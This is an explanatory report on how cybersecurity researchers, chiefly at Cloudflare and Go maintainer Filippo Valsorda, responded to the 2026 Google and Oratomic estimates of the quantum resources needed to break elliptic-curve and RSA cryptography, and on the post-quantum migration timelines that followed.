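# How cybersecurity researchers reacted to the 2026 Google and Oratomic papers on quantum code-breaking

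## The two papers and the encryption they concern

Public-key cryptography is a family of methods that let strangers agree on secrets and check each other's signatures over an open network. Each party has two matching keys, a public one that anybody may see and a private one that the owner keeps secret. The two older kinds of public-key cryptography, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, rest on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful time. A large and reliable enough quantum computer could solve these problems and break both, but nobody has built one. Specialists call such a machine a "cryptographically relevant quantum computer", or CRQC, and Q-Day is the nickname for the day one first works.

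On 30 and 31 March 2026, a team led from Google and a team at Oratomic, a startup in Pasadena, California, released separate papers on how large a quantum computer would have to be to break codes. Both teams estimated that it could be far smaller than earlier work had suggested. Cybersecurity researchers then argued publicly about how to respond and how quickly.

### What a visit to a bank's website relies on

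When a customer opens a bank's website, the browser and the bank's server exchange a few messages under a protocol called TLS (Transport Layer Security) before the login page loads. Public-key cryptography serves two purposes in that exchange.

One job is to keep the session secret. The browser and server each generate a private number, send each other a public value derived from it, and combine the value they receive with their own private number. Both end up with the same secret, but an eavesdropper who sees every message does not learn it. They then use that secret as the key to encrypt the rest of the session, including passwords and balances, with a conventional cipher such as AES.

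These steps don't prove to the customer that the server belongs to the bank, since a thief's server could run them too. So the bank's server also signs the exchange with a private key and sends a certificate. The certificate is a statement that the matching public key belongs to the bank's web address, signed by an organisation the browser maker trusts. The browser checks the signatures. Authentication means proving who a person, server or software publisher is, usually with a digital signature.

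A quantum computer threatens both jobs for the same reason. In RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, anyone could in principle compute the private key from the public one, but an ordinary computer would take too long. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that would do it quickly. The conventional cipher holds up better against quantum attack. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026) puts the best quantum attack on AES-128, the smallest version of that cipher, at about 2<sup>64</sup> steps that must run one after another. The US standards agency NIST still approves AES-128.

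The two threats begin at different times, though. A spy can record the customer's encrypted session today and read it once a code-breaking quantum computer exists, a practice called "harvest now, decrypt later". Forgery works only if an attacker has such a computer while browsers still accept the old signatures. The attacker could then pose as the bank without the browser showing any warning. The same applies to many other uses of elliptic-curve signatures, including software updates, electronic passports and administrators' access to cloud servers.

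The remedy is post-quantum cryptography, which consists of public-key methods that run on ordinary computers and are designed to resist quantum attacks. NIST standardised the first of these methods in August 2024, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signing. Both rest on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. These problems have withstood every known attack, but nobody has proved that they are hard for a quantum computer. Żarski and colleagues recount that the designers of HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that had survived two rounds of NIST's evaluation, withdrew it in July 2026 after other researchers published an attack.

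Episodes like that explain the appeal of hybrid schemes, which run an old and a post-quantum method together so that an attacker has to break both. If a browser and a bank add the new method but still accept the old one alone, an attacker who can interfere with their messages may trick them into using only the old one. This is called a downgrade attack. Żarski and colleagues judge that organisations can replace key agreement now at little cost and that authentication is the hard part.

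### Google's estimate

Researchers measure the size of a quantum computer in physical and logical qubits. Physical qubits are the hardware, and they make frequent errors. Error correction combines multiple physical qubits, often hundreds, into one reliable logical qubit. Any estimate of what an attack requires must therefore include the number of logical qubits and operations in the calculation and the number of physical qubits needed to provide those logical qubits.

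Google's advance was mostly in the logical layer. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, studied secp256k1, the elliptic curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use for signatures. Seven of the nine authors work at Google Quantum AI; the others are Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation and the Stanford cryptographer Dan Boneh. The paper gives two versions of the calculation that would break secp256k1. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, the elementary operations that largely determine the running time. The other needs at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates.

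The Google paper estimates that either variant would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits on superconducting hardware, the kind Google builds. A full run would take 18 or 23 minutes, depending on the variant. The press more often quoted the paper's nine-minute figure, which assumes that the machine has done half the work before it receives the key it is to break.

The design by Babbush and colleagues uses 1,200 logical qubits. An earlier one by Chevignard and colleagues used only 1,100, but it needed more than 100 billion Toffoli gates and would have taken impossibly long to run. Daniel Litinski had brought the gates down to roughly 200 million, but with more than twice as many logical qubits. Babbush and colleagues kept both numbers low at once. Babbush and Neven (2026) announced the paper on 31 March in a post, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*,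 which describes an approximately 20-fold cut in physical qubits. That cut is relative to Litinski's figure of about nine million, which was for a photonic machine (one that computes with light), so the comparison is between different types of hardware.

### Oratomic's estimate

Oratomic's team worked on the physical layer of a different kind of machine, whose qubits are single uncharged atoms that laser beams hold in place and move around. The manuscript of *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is dated 31 March. All nine authors list Oratomic as an affiliation. Five also belong to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), including John Preskill, one of the founders of the field, and one also belongs to the University of California, Berkeley.

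Because atoms can move, any qubit can interact with any other, which allows error-correcting codes that pack logical qubits much more densely than the usual code on a flat superconducting chip. The smallest machine in the paper has 9,739 physical qubits, hence the title, but it would be very slow. QuTech (2026), a quantum research institute in Delft, interprets the paper as estimating that a machine of about that size would take almost three years to break one 256-bit elliptic-curve key and a century to break a 2,048-bit RSA key (RSA-2048).

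Larger machines would be faster. Cain and colleagues project that a machine with about 26,000 qubits could break P-256, a curve in common use on the web, in 10 days, though their abstract understates this as "just a few days". Breaking RSA-2048 would take 97 days and about 102,000 qubits. They call the estimates for these larger machines preliminary, and Jeff Thompson, a Princeton physicist who heads a rival atomic-computing firm, told TIME that many of the paper's assumptions are "untested".

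The authors have a financial stake in the design. *Oratomic raises $475M for neutral-atom quantum computing, Universal Quantum nets $100M+* (Dotson, 2026) reports that Oratomic had raised $775 million in all by October 2026, at a valuation of $5.5 billion. This stake is a reason to read the more hopeful statements about hardware with some care, but not to disbelieve the arithmetic, which outsiders can check against the published part of the design.

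### Two papers, released in March

Google's paper and the Oratomic paper were separate, but much of the coverage ran in April and left readers with the impression of a single joint result. The "joint research paper" that CyberScoop mentioned was a collaboration between Caltech, Oratomic and the University of California. Quanta Magazine (2026) correctly referred to "two different groups" on 3 April. The current version of Google's paper is dated 17 April, which probably added to the confusion. The paper has since appeared in the journal *PRX Quantum*, according to the reference list of *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026).

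The Google paper describes a superconducting machine with up to half a million qubits that could break encryption in minutes. The Oratomic paper describes an atomic machine with 10,000 qubits that would need to run for years. Claims that 10,000 qubits could break encryption in minutes combine one number from each paper. Much of the difference in speed comes from the hardware. The Google team assumes a round of error correction every microsecond, while the Oratomic team assumes one every millisecond.

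The Oratomic paper relies partly on Google's, which weakens the idea that the two confirm each other. For their elliptic-curve estimates, Cain and colleagues took the logical totals from Google's paper and worked out how few atoms could supply them. (Google's totals are for secp256k1 and the Oratomic abstract refers to P-256, but both curves have 256-bit keys and Cain and colleagues treat them as one case.) If Google's totals turned out to be too low, Oratomic's elliptic-curve estimates would be too low as well. Oratomic's contribution was to reduce the number of physical qubits needed for each logical qubit, from roughly 350 to 400 in Google's machine to about eight in Oratomic's smallest.

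### How far the estimates have fallen

RSA-2048 is the traditional benchmark for estimating how large a quantum computer must be to break encryption. In 2019 Craig Gidney, later a co-author of the Google paper, and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking it would take 20 million physical qubits. In 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to under one million. In February 2026 Webster and colleagues proposed the "Pinnacle" architecture, which would need about 98,000. It would also require superconducting chips with far more connections between qubits than anyone has gotten to work.

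| Estimate | Key attacked | Hardware | Physical qubits | Time for one key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | Superconducting | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Superconducting | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | RSA-2048 | Superconducting, extra connections | About 98,000 | About a month |
| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Superconducting | Under 500,000 | 18 or 23 minutes |
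| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Neutral atoms | 11,961 | 264 days |
| The same | 256-bit elliptic curve | Neutral atoms | About 26,000 | 10 days |
| The same | RSA-2048 | Neutral atoms | About 102,000 | 97 days |

The rows rest on different assumptions, so small gaps between them mean little. Elliptic-curve keys take fewer quantum resources to break than RSA keys of similar strength against ordinary computers, because they are almost ten times shorter. The older estimates for RSA had therefore made the threat to elliptic curves look further off than it was. Researchers had also spent much more effort on reducing the resources needed to attack RSA, and Babbush and colleagues suggest that the elliptic-curve figures may fall further for that reason.

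### The machines that exist

Today's hardware falls far short of Google's requirement of half a million physical qubits. Żarski and colleagues, whose evidence runs to 30 September 2026, put current devices at hundreds to a few thousand. IBM's Condor, a superconducting processor, has 1,121 (Euronews, 2025), less than a four-hundredth of the requirement. IBM plans up to 1,080 qubits for its 2028 system, so it is evidently not prioritizing qubit count. Quality matters too, and *Why this 98-qubit quantum computer is a big deal* (Vicinanza, 2026) describes Helios, which drew attention for its accuracy with only 98 qubits.

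For atoms, the raw count has already passed the 9,739 qubits of Oratomic's smallest design. The largest arrays grew from 1,180 atoms in 2023 to 6,100 in 2025 and about 11,000 in 2026 (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Neutral Atom Quantum Computing*). A group centred on Tsinghua University in Beijing built the 2026 array, which held 11,022 atoms on average (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Trapping 11,000 Atoms in a Tweezer Array Generated by a Single Metasurface*).

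The Tsinghua group, however, ran no calculation with its atoms. It let them fall at random into about 60 per cent of 18,225 traps and photographed them, and it names an array without gaps as the next milestone. The 6,100 atoms at Caltech had not been used for computing either when the Oratomic paper came out. Cain and colleagues themselves give a ceiling of about 500 qubits for error-corrected processing with atoms. A landmark experiment from Harvard and the company QuEra used 280 atoms to make 48 logical qubits and ran programs of hundreds of logical gates. The attack needs about 1,200 logical qubits and at least 70 million gates. The shortfall in gates, which headlines about trapped atoms do not show, looks much worse than the shortfall in qubits.

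### What the teams kept back, and what AI did

Google's researchers used to publish such work in full, including the quantum circuits, which are the step-by-step designs of the calculation. This time Babbush and colleagues withheld the circuits because an attacker might one day use them. They still published the total resources an attack would need, because defenders who overestimate that figure may wait too long. In place of the circuits they released a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Outsiders can use it to check that the team has a circuit of the stated size for the most demanding part of the calculation, but it doesn't show whether anyone can build a quantum computer to run it.

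How much Oratomic held back is less clear. Its paper describes much of the design, but the fastest versions rely on error-correcting codes that are left to a later publication, and it includes no zero-knowledge proof. Ostrovsky (2026), in *AI Helped Spark a Quantum Breakthrough. The World 'Is Not Prepared'*, a TIME article of 7 April, reports that the team thought carefully about which parts of its methods it could responsibly publish. Both teams spoke to the US government before going public.

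The Oratomic draft does not mention AI, but its authors told TIME that AI had been "instrumental" in developing their algorithm. Robert Huang (Hsin-Yuan Huang on the paper) said the key algorithms at first performed about 1,000 times worse than in the final version, too badly for the scheme to work. Huang then tried OpenEvolve, an open-source tool that has language models such as Gemini and Claude propose variations on a program and keeps the better ones for the next round. Huang had not expected it to find anything useful, but it went through thousands of ideas and combined earlier results in a way Huang called novel. Huang thinks that without it the team would have tried a few approaches and given up.

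The team spent months verifying the result before it was confident enough to share it. Preskill told Ostrovsky that people still led the research, choosing the questions and steering the AI towards useful answers. This account comes entirely from the authors, who have a company to promote. Dolev Bluvstein, another founder, said a follow-up paper would describe the use of AI in detail.

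## Bas Westerbaan's warning and Cloudflare's 2029 plan

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between many websites and their visitors, blocking attacks and speeding up delivery. Bas Westerbaan leads its work on post-quantum cryptography. On 7 April 2026, a week after the two papers came out, Ostrovsky quoted his reaction in TIME: "It's a real shock." The same day, Cloudflare brought its own deadline for moving to post-quantum cryptography forward to 2029.

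Westerbaan also told TIME that "almost every system in the world becomes vulnerable altogether to a quantum attacker." Data could leak, attackers could extort money, and businesses could go offline. These risks arise only if a quantum computer that can break today's encryption is built before the move to post-quantum cryptography is complete.

A week later Cloudflare (2026) broadcast an interview with Westerbaan, whose doctorate was on the theory behind quantum computing. The host, João Tomé, said Westerbaan usually dismissed quantum news as hype. Westerbaan had originally expected no code-breaking machine before 2035, and said the March results took some getting used to. He said companies already cope with data breaches and ransomware every day, but one at a time, whereas a code-breaking quantum computer would expose every unprepared system at once.

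### Three kinds of progress that multiply

Cloudflare (2026) published Westerbaan's reasoning on 7 April in the post *Cloudflare targets 2029 for full post-quantum security*. Breaking encryption with a quantum computer requires progress in hardware, error correction and software. Different groups work on each, and a gain in one multiplies the gains in the others.

The number of physical qubits a machine needs is roughly the number of logical qubits in the calculation times the number of physical qubits behind each one. If a calculation needs 2,400 logical qubits and each takes 1,000 physical qubits, which Westerbaan gives as typical for superconducting chips, the machine needs 2.4 million physical qubits. Software that halves the number of logical qubits would cut this to 1.2 million. Error correction that uses eight physical qubits per logical qubit instead of 1,000 would alone cut it to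 19,200. Both together would cut it to 9,600, which is close to Oratomic's smallest design.

Hardware determines how many qubits a laboratory can build and also affects error correction, since movable atoms allow more compact codes. According to Westerbaan, neutral atoms proved easier to scale up in 2025 than researchers had expected. Oratomic then found better codes for them, and Google reduced the size of the calculation. Westerbaan concluded that Q-Day should now be expected well before the usual estimates of 2035 or later, and that neutral atoms were the leading approach.

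Two figures in the post make Oratomic's machine seem smaller and faster than the one the paper describes, although the multiplication still holds. Westerbaan says breaking P-256 requires 10,000 qubits but leaves out the running time, which is almost three years for a machine of that size. He also says each logical qubit takes three or four atoms. Oratomic's smallest machine uses about eight per logical qubit overall, presumably because it needs more atoms than the ones that store the data.

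Westerbaan also points to the number of competing designs. Laboratories are pursuing neutral atoms, superconducting circuits, trapped ions, light and other approaches, and to dismiss the threat "you'd have to believe that every single approach will hit a wall." This is a good argument if the approaches succeed or fail independently. Five such approaches, each with a one-in-five chance of success, would have about a two-in-three chance of producing at least one success. But the approaches share some problems, including the need to run tens of millions of reliable operations in a row, which nobody has come close to doing on any hardware. If that turned out to be the hard part, the chance of at least one success would be much lower.

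A viewer asked why anyone should worry when quantum computers have not yet properly factored 21. Westerbaan replied that error correction requires a large fixed overhead before even a small calculation will run, so a machine that can reliably factor small numbers is already most of the way to factoring large ones. He borrowed a comparison from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that nobody should expect a small nuclear explosion first, because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. The post therefore recommends watching for the last missing capabilities of each type of machine rather than tracking factoring records. This may become harder because Westerbaan expects more of the research to disappear from public view.

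### Why forged identity moves ahead of recorded traffic

Organisations that prepared for quantum computers before 2026 mostly worked on keeping data secret, because spies can already record encrypted traffic and decrypt it later. Forging certificates and signatures requires a working quantum computer. Westerbaan writes that if such a machine is decades away, switching to quantum-resistant certificates and signatures adds work without any benefit.

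If a quantum computer that can break current cryptography is only a few years away, replacing vulnerable authentication becomes more urgent than replacing vulnerable encryption. Cloudflare wrote in its post that "data leaks are severe, but broken authentication is catastrophic." An attacker who decrypts a recording can read it, but an attacker who reaches a live system needs only one trusted key that the defenders forgot to replace. With a forged administrator's login, the attacker can also change or delete data, or shut the system down and demand money. With a forged software publisher's signature, the attacker can send out a malicious program as a routine update that victims' computers will install automatically.

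Authentication also takes longer to upgrade, and Westerbaan expects the work to take "years, not months". If it takes three years and a code-breaking machine appears in 2030, a company that starts in 2026 will finish in time, but one that starts in 2028 will be vulnerable for a year. Even someone who thinks 2030 is unlikely might therefore want to start now.

Westerbaan's case for urgency rests partly on the inference that Google fears a code-breaking quantum computer could arrive as early as 2030. Westerbaan bases this on Google's decisions to set its own 2029 deadline and put authentication first, but acknowledged in the interview that Google does not say so directly. A company that expected Q-Day in 2035 might also start early on a job that takes years, which weakens the inference.

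The new order also suits Cloudflare better than it suits organisations that have done nothing yet. In 2022, Cloudflare turned on post-quantum key agreement for the websites it serves. A hospital that still uses only the old method gives spies more traffic to record every day, and it can usually fix that with a software update. In the same broadcast, Sharon Goldberg, a senior product director at Cloudflare, advised companies to check which of their suppliers offer post-quantum encryption now, because few other post-quantum products are on the market, and then to ask those suppliers about their plans for authentication.

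### Thirty-six keys a year

Westerbaan expects the first code-breaking machines to be scarce and expensive, and recommends replacing long-lived keys first. Oratomic projects that breaking one elliptic-curve key would take ten days. At that rate, a machine that never stopped for repairs could break about 36 keys in a year, so its owner would have to choose them carefully.

An attacker who needed ten days to break a key would gain little from targeting session keys, because a browser and a server normally agree on a fresh secret for each session, so breaking one would reveal only one conversation. The key behind an ordinary website's certificate would be more useful, since the attacker could pose as that site until the certificate expired or somebody revoked it. A root certificate's private key would be far more useful, because browsers trust its holder to vouch for other certificates, and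 an attacker who broke it could impersonate almost any website. Similarly, an attacker who broke a software-signing key could send malicious code to every computer that accepts the publisher's updates.

The Domain Name System, which translates web addresses into the numerical addresses of servers, also has keys of this kind. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures to its answers, in a chain that starts from a single root. In *1.1.1.1 now supports post-quantum DNSSEC*, Neuteboom and Westerbaan describe the danger at the root as "break once, forge everywhere". They point out that changing lower keys more often would not help, because an attacker could target a key higher up the chain.

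The yearly total depends heavily on the machine and the key:

| Time to break one key | Basis | Keys in a year of continuous running |
|---|---|---|
| 264 days | Oratomic, elliptic curve, 11,961 atoms | 1 |
| 97 days | Oratomic, RSA-2048, about 102,000 atoms | 3 |
| 10 days | Oratomic, elliptic curve, about 26,000 atoms | 36 |
| 18 to 23 minutes | Google, elliptic curve, under 500,000 superconducting qubits | About 23,000 to 29,000 |

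At 36 keys a year, most organisations would face more urgent threats. In Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline as researchers narrow the path*, Goldberg asks why criminals would bother with a quantum computer while employees still click on malicious links. The most likely early victims are the few organisations whose keys give access to many other systems.

Recorded sessions become worth attacking once an attacker can break 20,000 or more keys a year. Cloudflare suggests in its post that the owner of a fast machine might give up forgery and only read old traffic, because forgery, unlike reading, can leave traces. Sophie Schmieg of Google compares this to the breaking of the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War, which the Allies kept secret so that they could go on reading messages. Against such an attacker, the defenders' most urgent problem would again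 be keeping traffic secret. The attacker would still have to choose which sessions to attack, since Cloudflare alone opens tens of billions of connections a day to its customers' servers.

Nobody knows which kind of quantum computer will be able to break keys first. In the interview, Westerbaan expected the first neutral-atom machines to take hours or days to break each key, and a mature superconducting machine to take perhaps a minute. An organisation that protected only its long-lived keys would be assuming that the slower kind will come first.

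### Turning off the old methods and changing the passwords

Adding post-quantum signatures does not protect a system that still accepts the old ones. In *Automatic Key Exchange*, Ahmad, Jamal and Krivit give the example of a website's server that holds two certificates, an old one for older software and a new post-quantum one. An attacker positioned between Cloudflare and that server can remove the new certificate. Cloudflare then sees only the old one, assumes the server has nothing better, and accepts an old-style signature that the attacker has forged. To prevent this downgrade attack, Cloudflare has to stop trusting the old kind of certificate for that server.

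A company can do this for systems it controls at both ends, but nobody can do it on the open web, because websites still have to serve people with old browsers. Westerbaan names two partial remedies. One is a post-quantum version of HSTS, an existing mechanism that lets a website tell browsers to use only secure connections to it in future. The other is certificate transparency, the public logs in which certificate authorities record the certificates they issue. Ahmad and colleagues mention another proposal, in which a certificate authority adds a post-quantum signature to an old-style certificate to confirm that the site has no new-style one.

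Cloudflare has already built downgrade protection into 1.1.1.1, its public service for looking up web addresses. If the level above a domain has a record showing that the domain uses ML-DSA, the service rejects any answer signed only with an older algorithm. Neuteboom and Westerbaan explain that this is stricter than normal practice, in which such services should accept any single valid signature path. The protection is complete only when every level up to the root has switched. The root has not, and nearly all DNSSEC signatures in use are still vulnerable.

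After an organisation turns off the old methods, it still has to replace its passwords and access tokens. Suppose an employee logged in over an old-style connection in 2025 and an attacker recorded it. If the company upgrades everything else but keeps the same password, the attacker can decrypt the recording after Q-Day, read the password and log in through the new, quantum-safe system.

In its post, Cloudflare also asks companies to consider the risk from every business they depend on, including banks and utilities with which they may exchange no encrypted data. A manufacturer with perfect cryptography would still have to stop work if an attacker took down its electricity supplier.

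### How much already has protection

"Almost every system" seems hard to reconcile with Cloudflare's own figures. In April, more than 65% of human traffic to Cloudflare used post-quantum encryption. heise online's *Cloudflare Report* cites 52% from the company's 2025 review and attributes the growth mainly to browser updates. The latest figure is 73%, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (4 December 2026).

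These percentages count connections on which the browser and Cloudflare agree on a secret by a post-quantum method, usually a hybrid one. A spy who records such a connection today won't be able to decrypt it later with a quantum computer. But the percentages don't cover identity checks, which, as GeekRadar points out, still rely on old-style certificates on the same connections, so an attacker could impersonate the sites on Q-Day.

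The figures also exclude connections beyond Cloudflare's network. When a page is not in Cloudflare's store, Cloudflare opens a second connection to fetch it from the customer's server. Ahmad and colleagues found in September that only 12.8% of these servers supported the new method, up from 0.5% in 2023. The new method can therefore protect a visitor's password on its way to Cloudflare but not on its way to the customer's server.

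Most systems are not websites behind Cloudflare. Goldberg told Help Net Security that governments, banks and telecommunications companies had made more progress than health care, technology and consumer businesses. Goldberg sees the most exposed industries as those with equipment that is hard to update, such as cars, satellites and utilities. Westerbaan made the same point in the interview, asking whether people looked forward to replacing a car because of its remote control.

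Westerbaan's statement is accurate for authentication, where hardly anything on the public web had changed by April. It was already too broad for the secrecy of web traffic, since most people's connections to Cloudflare were protected on at least the first part of the route. It also doesn't mean that almost every system would be harmed. Conventional ciphers such as AES-128 need no replacement, as Westerbaan stressed in the interview, and some weaknesses hardly matter. For example, a quantum computer may be able to open the gate of an office car park, but Westerbaan doubts that anyone would use one to park for free.

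Every unprepared system would become breakable almost "all at once", but a machine that needs ten days per key could attack only a few of them. Westerbaan accepts that Q-Day may be more of a period than a day, beginning with slow, expensive attacks that may work only on elliptic curves. Sudden chaos would require either a fast machine or a broken key that thousands of other systems depend on.

### What Cloudflare stands to gain

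Cloudflare sells security products, and fear of quantum computers helps it sell them. In a press release five weeks before the papers appeared, Cloudflare (2026) called Cloudflare One the "first and only" platform of its kind to support modern post-quantum encryption. Cloudflare One is a bundle of services, with free and paid plans, that connects a company's staff and offices to the applications they use. The April post advises businesses to require post-quantum support in everything they buy, which favours suppliers that already have it. For equipment that can't be updated, Goldberg suggests sending its traffic through quantum-safe tunnels, which Cloudflare also provides.

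On the other hand, Cloudflare promises every post-quantum upgrade free to customers on all plans. Free upgrades may still attract customers to its other services, but they give the company less reason to exaggerate the danger than charging for them would. Cloudflare also began this work in 2019, when its own specialist thought the danger was more than 15 years away. Any cryptographer can check the arguments about forged keys and downgrades, but accepting the traffic percentages requires trusting Cloudflare's measurements of its own network.

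### The milestones, and a new date

In April Cloudflare set three intermediate targets ahead of its 2029 deadline and said they might change. By early December it had met the first target and moved the final deadline earlier.

| Target set in April | What should support post-quantum authentication | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | Connections from Cloudflare to customers' servers | Available since June |
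| Mid-2027 | Connections from visitors to Cloudflare | Cloudflare aims to be ready to issue certificates by the end of March 2027 |
| Early 2028 | Cloudflare One | Falls under the new deadline of the end of 2027 |
| 2029 | Everything Cloudflare runs | Moved to the end of 2027 |

Cloudflare's *Post-quantum ML-DSA certificates for Authenticated Origin Pulls and Custom Origin Trust Store* (2026) announced the first of these on 17 June. Authenticated Origin Pulls lets a customer's server check that it is talking to Cloudflare, and Custom Origin Trust Store lets Cloudflare check the customer's server.

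The work did not go entirely smoothly. Valenta and Guthrie admit in *Post-quantum authentication to origins is now supported* that Cloudflare had put off updating a basic encryption library in one of its systems for four years. The new version enforced a rule about certificates that the old one had ignored. Despite weeks of testing and a slow release, the update caused an incident on 10 June by rejecting a small number of customers' certificates. Cloudflare withdrew it, made an exception for the faulty certificates and tried again. The trouble came from old software and certificates that did not follow the rules, not from quantum technology, and other organisations can expect many similar problems.

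Meeting the milestone made protection available, but to get it customers have to create ML-DSA certificates, install them and stop trusting the old kind. Valenta and Guthrie describe the other feature as free on every plan, but the one for checking a customer's server requires a separate product, Advanced Certificate Manager, which fits awkwardly with the promise of no extra cost.

The next milestone affects far more people, because it covers the certificates that browsers check. The main difficulty is the size of the new signatures. The smallest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a P-256 signature, and a website may have to send several at the start of a visit. Cloudflare and Google are working with others on Merkle Tree Certificates, which avoid most of this extra data. The certificate authority enters many certificates in a shared log and signs the log as a whole. A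 website then needs to send only a short proof that its certificate is in the log, if the browser already has the signed reference data.

Zorz (2026) reports in *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* that Cloudflare will issue these certificates itself and has applied to four root programs, which browser and software makers use to decide which certificate authorities to trust. Cloudflare has completed a pilot with Chrome but still needs approval before Chrome will accept its certificates generally. If Cloudflare is ready to issue them in March 2027, it will be ahead of its April schedule. Visitors will benefit only once their browsers accept the certificates.

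Finding all the old cryptography inside the company is a large job in itself. Cloudflare's *Using AI to chart a course for our post-quantum migration* (2026) describes CryptoLabe, an internal AI tool that searches the company's code for old cryptography. Westerbaan said in the April interview that the news would have been much more worrying half a year earlier, before language models became so useful for this kind of routine work. Westerbaan did not yet trust them to write the cryptography.

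On 3 December Cloudflare (2026) moved its final deadline from 2029 to 2027, saying that AI-accelerated research had made the change more urgent. El Folio's *Cloudflare adelanta a 2027 toda su seguridad poscuántica* (2026) traces the decision to events in the preceding days. On 30 November Anthropic published new mathematics on the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Two days later US security agencies warned of discoveries that affect some of the cryptography in use. They did not say which, but said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (quoted in Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Cloudflare and seven other companies backed a faster move to the new standards.

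The December decision to move to lattice methods sooner came in the same week as an advance in attacking them. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) says the new attacks would need quantum computers that do not exist and would run for longer than the life of the galaxy. The hybrid key agreement on most of Cloudflare's traffic offers some further protection. The reasons given for the decision did not include a larger or better quantum computer, so the new date is not evidence that Westerbaan's April estimate of Q-Day was right.

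The 2027 deadline covers Cloudflare's own products and infrastructure. GeekRadar reports that the company will also require its critical suppliers to protect its data with post-quantum cryptography. Cloudflare has set no date for its customers' servers or for the browsers their visitors use.

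## Filippo Valsorda's case for replacing old cryptography now

Cloudflare writes much of its own software, so it can set its own deadline. Most organisations take their cryptography from shared code libraries, so their timing depends on the few engineers who maintain those libraries. One of them, Filippo Valsorda, maintains cryptography code for Go, a programming language popular for servers and cloud services, and works on the file-encryption tool age. He does this through Geomys, a group of professional maintainers whom companies such as Tailscale and Teleport pay on retainer.

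For months before the March papers, Valsorda had been drafting an article in which he advised engineers to deploy post-quantum key exchange at once but to take their time over signatures. Internet protocols were designed for small signatures, and the post-quantum scheme ML-DSA produces large ones. With a deadline of 2035, engineers could have redesigned the protocols first. About a week after the papers came out, Valsorda (2026) gave up on the draft, writing in *A Cryptography Engineer’s Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines* that it "is now wrong, alas".

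### What changed his mind

Valsorda based his case partly on the new resource estimates. He thought Google's paper focused too much on cryptocurrencies and too little on the bigger danger of an attacker posing as a website. Oratomic's machine would be slower, but he wrote that "even a single broken key per month can be catastrophic". Oratomic's smallest design is too slow to break a key a month, which would require a machine between the 12,000-atom and 26,000-atom designs in size.

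Valsorda gave more weight to how the specialists were behaving. Heather Adkins and Sophie Schmieg of Google had announced a 2029 deadline, the earliest anyone had set. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had publicly hinted that the danger was close. Speakers at a workshop a few weeks earlier had given much shorter timelines than two years before, and the new papers had already made some of those estimates out of date. Valsorda wrote that the old joke about quantum computers having been ten years away for thirty years was no longer true.

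### An argument about odds

Valsorda starts by saying he can't judge the science himself: "I don't actually know what all the physics in those papers means." His job is to assess risks for the people who rely on his code, so he considers what physicists and cryptographers are saying. Some credible experts warn of a code-breaking quantum computer by about 2030.

Valsorda thinks sceptics should ask whether they can be sure that a code-breaking quantum computer won't exist in 2030, rather than whether anyone can be sure that it will. A non-expert who wants to wait has to claim, against expert advice, that the chance is below 1 per cent, and Valsorda can't see what would justify that. He would want to act even if the most likely outcome were no such machine in our lifetimes, because users expect far better than even odds of being safe.

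Cryptographers are used to much smaller risks than 1 per cent. Valsorda mentions a reviewer who objected, correctly in his view, to a design that gave an attacker one chance in 537 million after an enormous effort. The usual target is about one in four billion. But a designer can often reach that target by making a number a few bits longer, while replacing the world's signatures takes years of work, so the same tolerance doesn't apply unchanged to that job.

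### How much the experts said

Deferring to experts is reasonable here, but the ones Valsorda cites do not fully support his argument. Adkins and Schmieg set a deadline for Google without predicting when a code-breaking quantum computer would exist. Aaronson offered a comparison with nuclear research in 1939 and 1940 that Valsorda himself calls vague. None of the three gives a probability for 2030 in the passages he quotes. Adkins and Schmieg also work for Google, which produced one of the papers, and Valsorda cites nobody who doubts the timeline.

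Disagreement among experts weakens the argument less than one might expect, because it doesn't need most of them to agree. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the sceptics are right and no machine will exist by 2030, and a 10 per cent chance that the worried experts are right. If the worried experts put the chance of a machine by then at 20 per cent, the overall chance is still 2 per cent. To get well below 1 per cent, the manager would have to be almost certain that the worried experts are wrong.

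### The cost of hurrying

Valsorda's argument is weaker on costs, because he sets a threshold for the probability without considering how much it would cost to act. If a company would lose $100 million by being unprepared, a 1 per cent chance of that loss justifies spending about $1 million to prevent it, but not obviously $20 million.

His post describes some of the difficulties as things engineers will have to put up with. Half of the cryptography packages in Go's standard library will become insecure. Some processors have protected areas that prove to outsiders which software they are running, but Valsorda had heard of no progress on giving them post-quantum keys, so he no longer relies on them. Cryptocurrencies and other systems that tie a user's identity to a key may have to either let attackers in or lock users out. Haste also causes failures, and Cloudflare's update in June was faulty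 even after weeks of testing.

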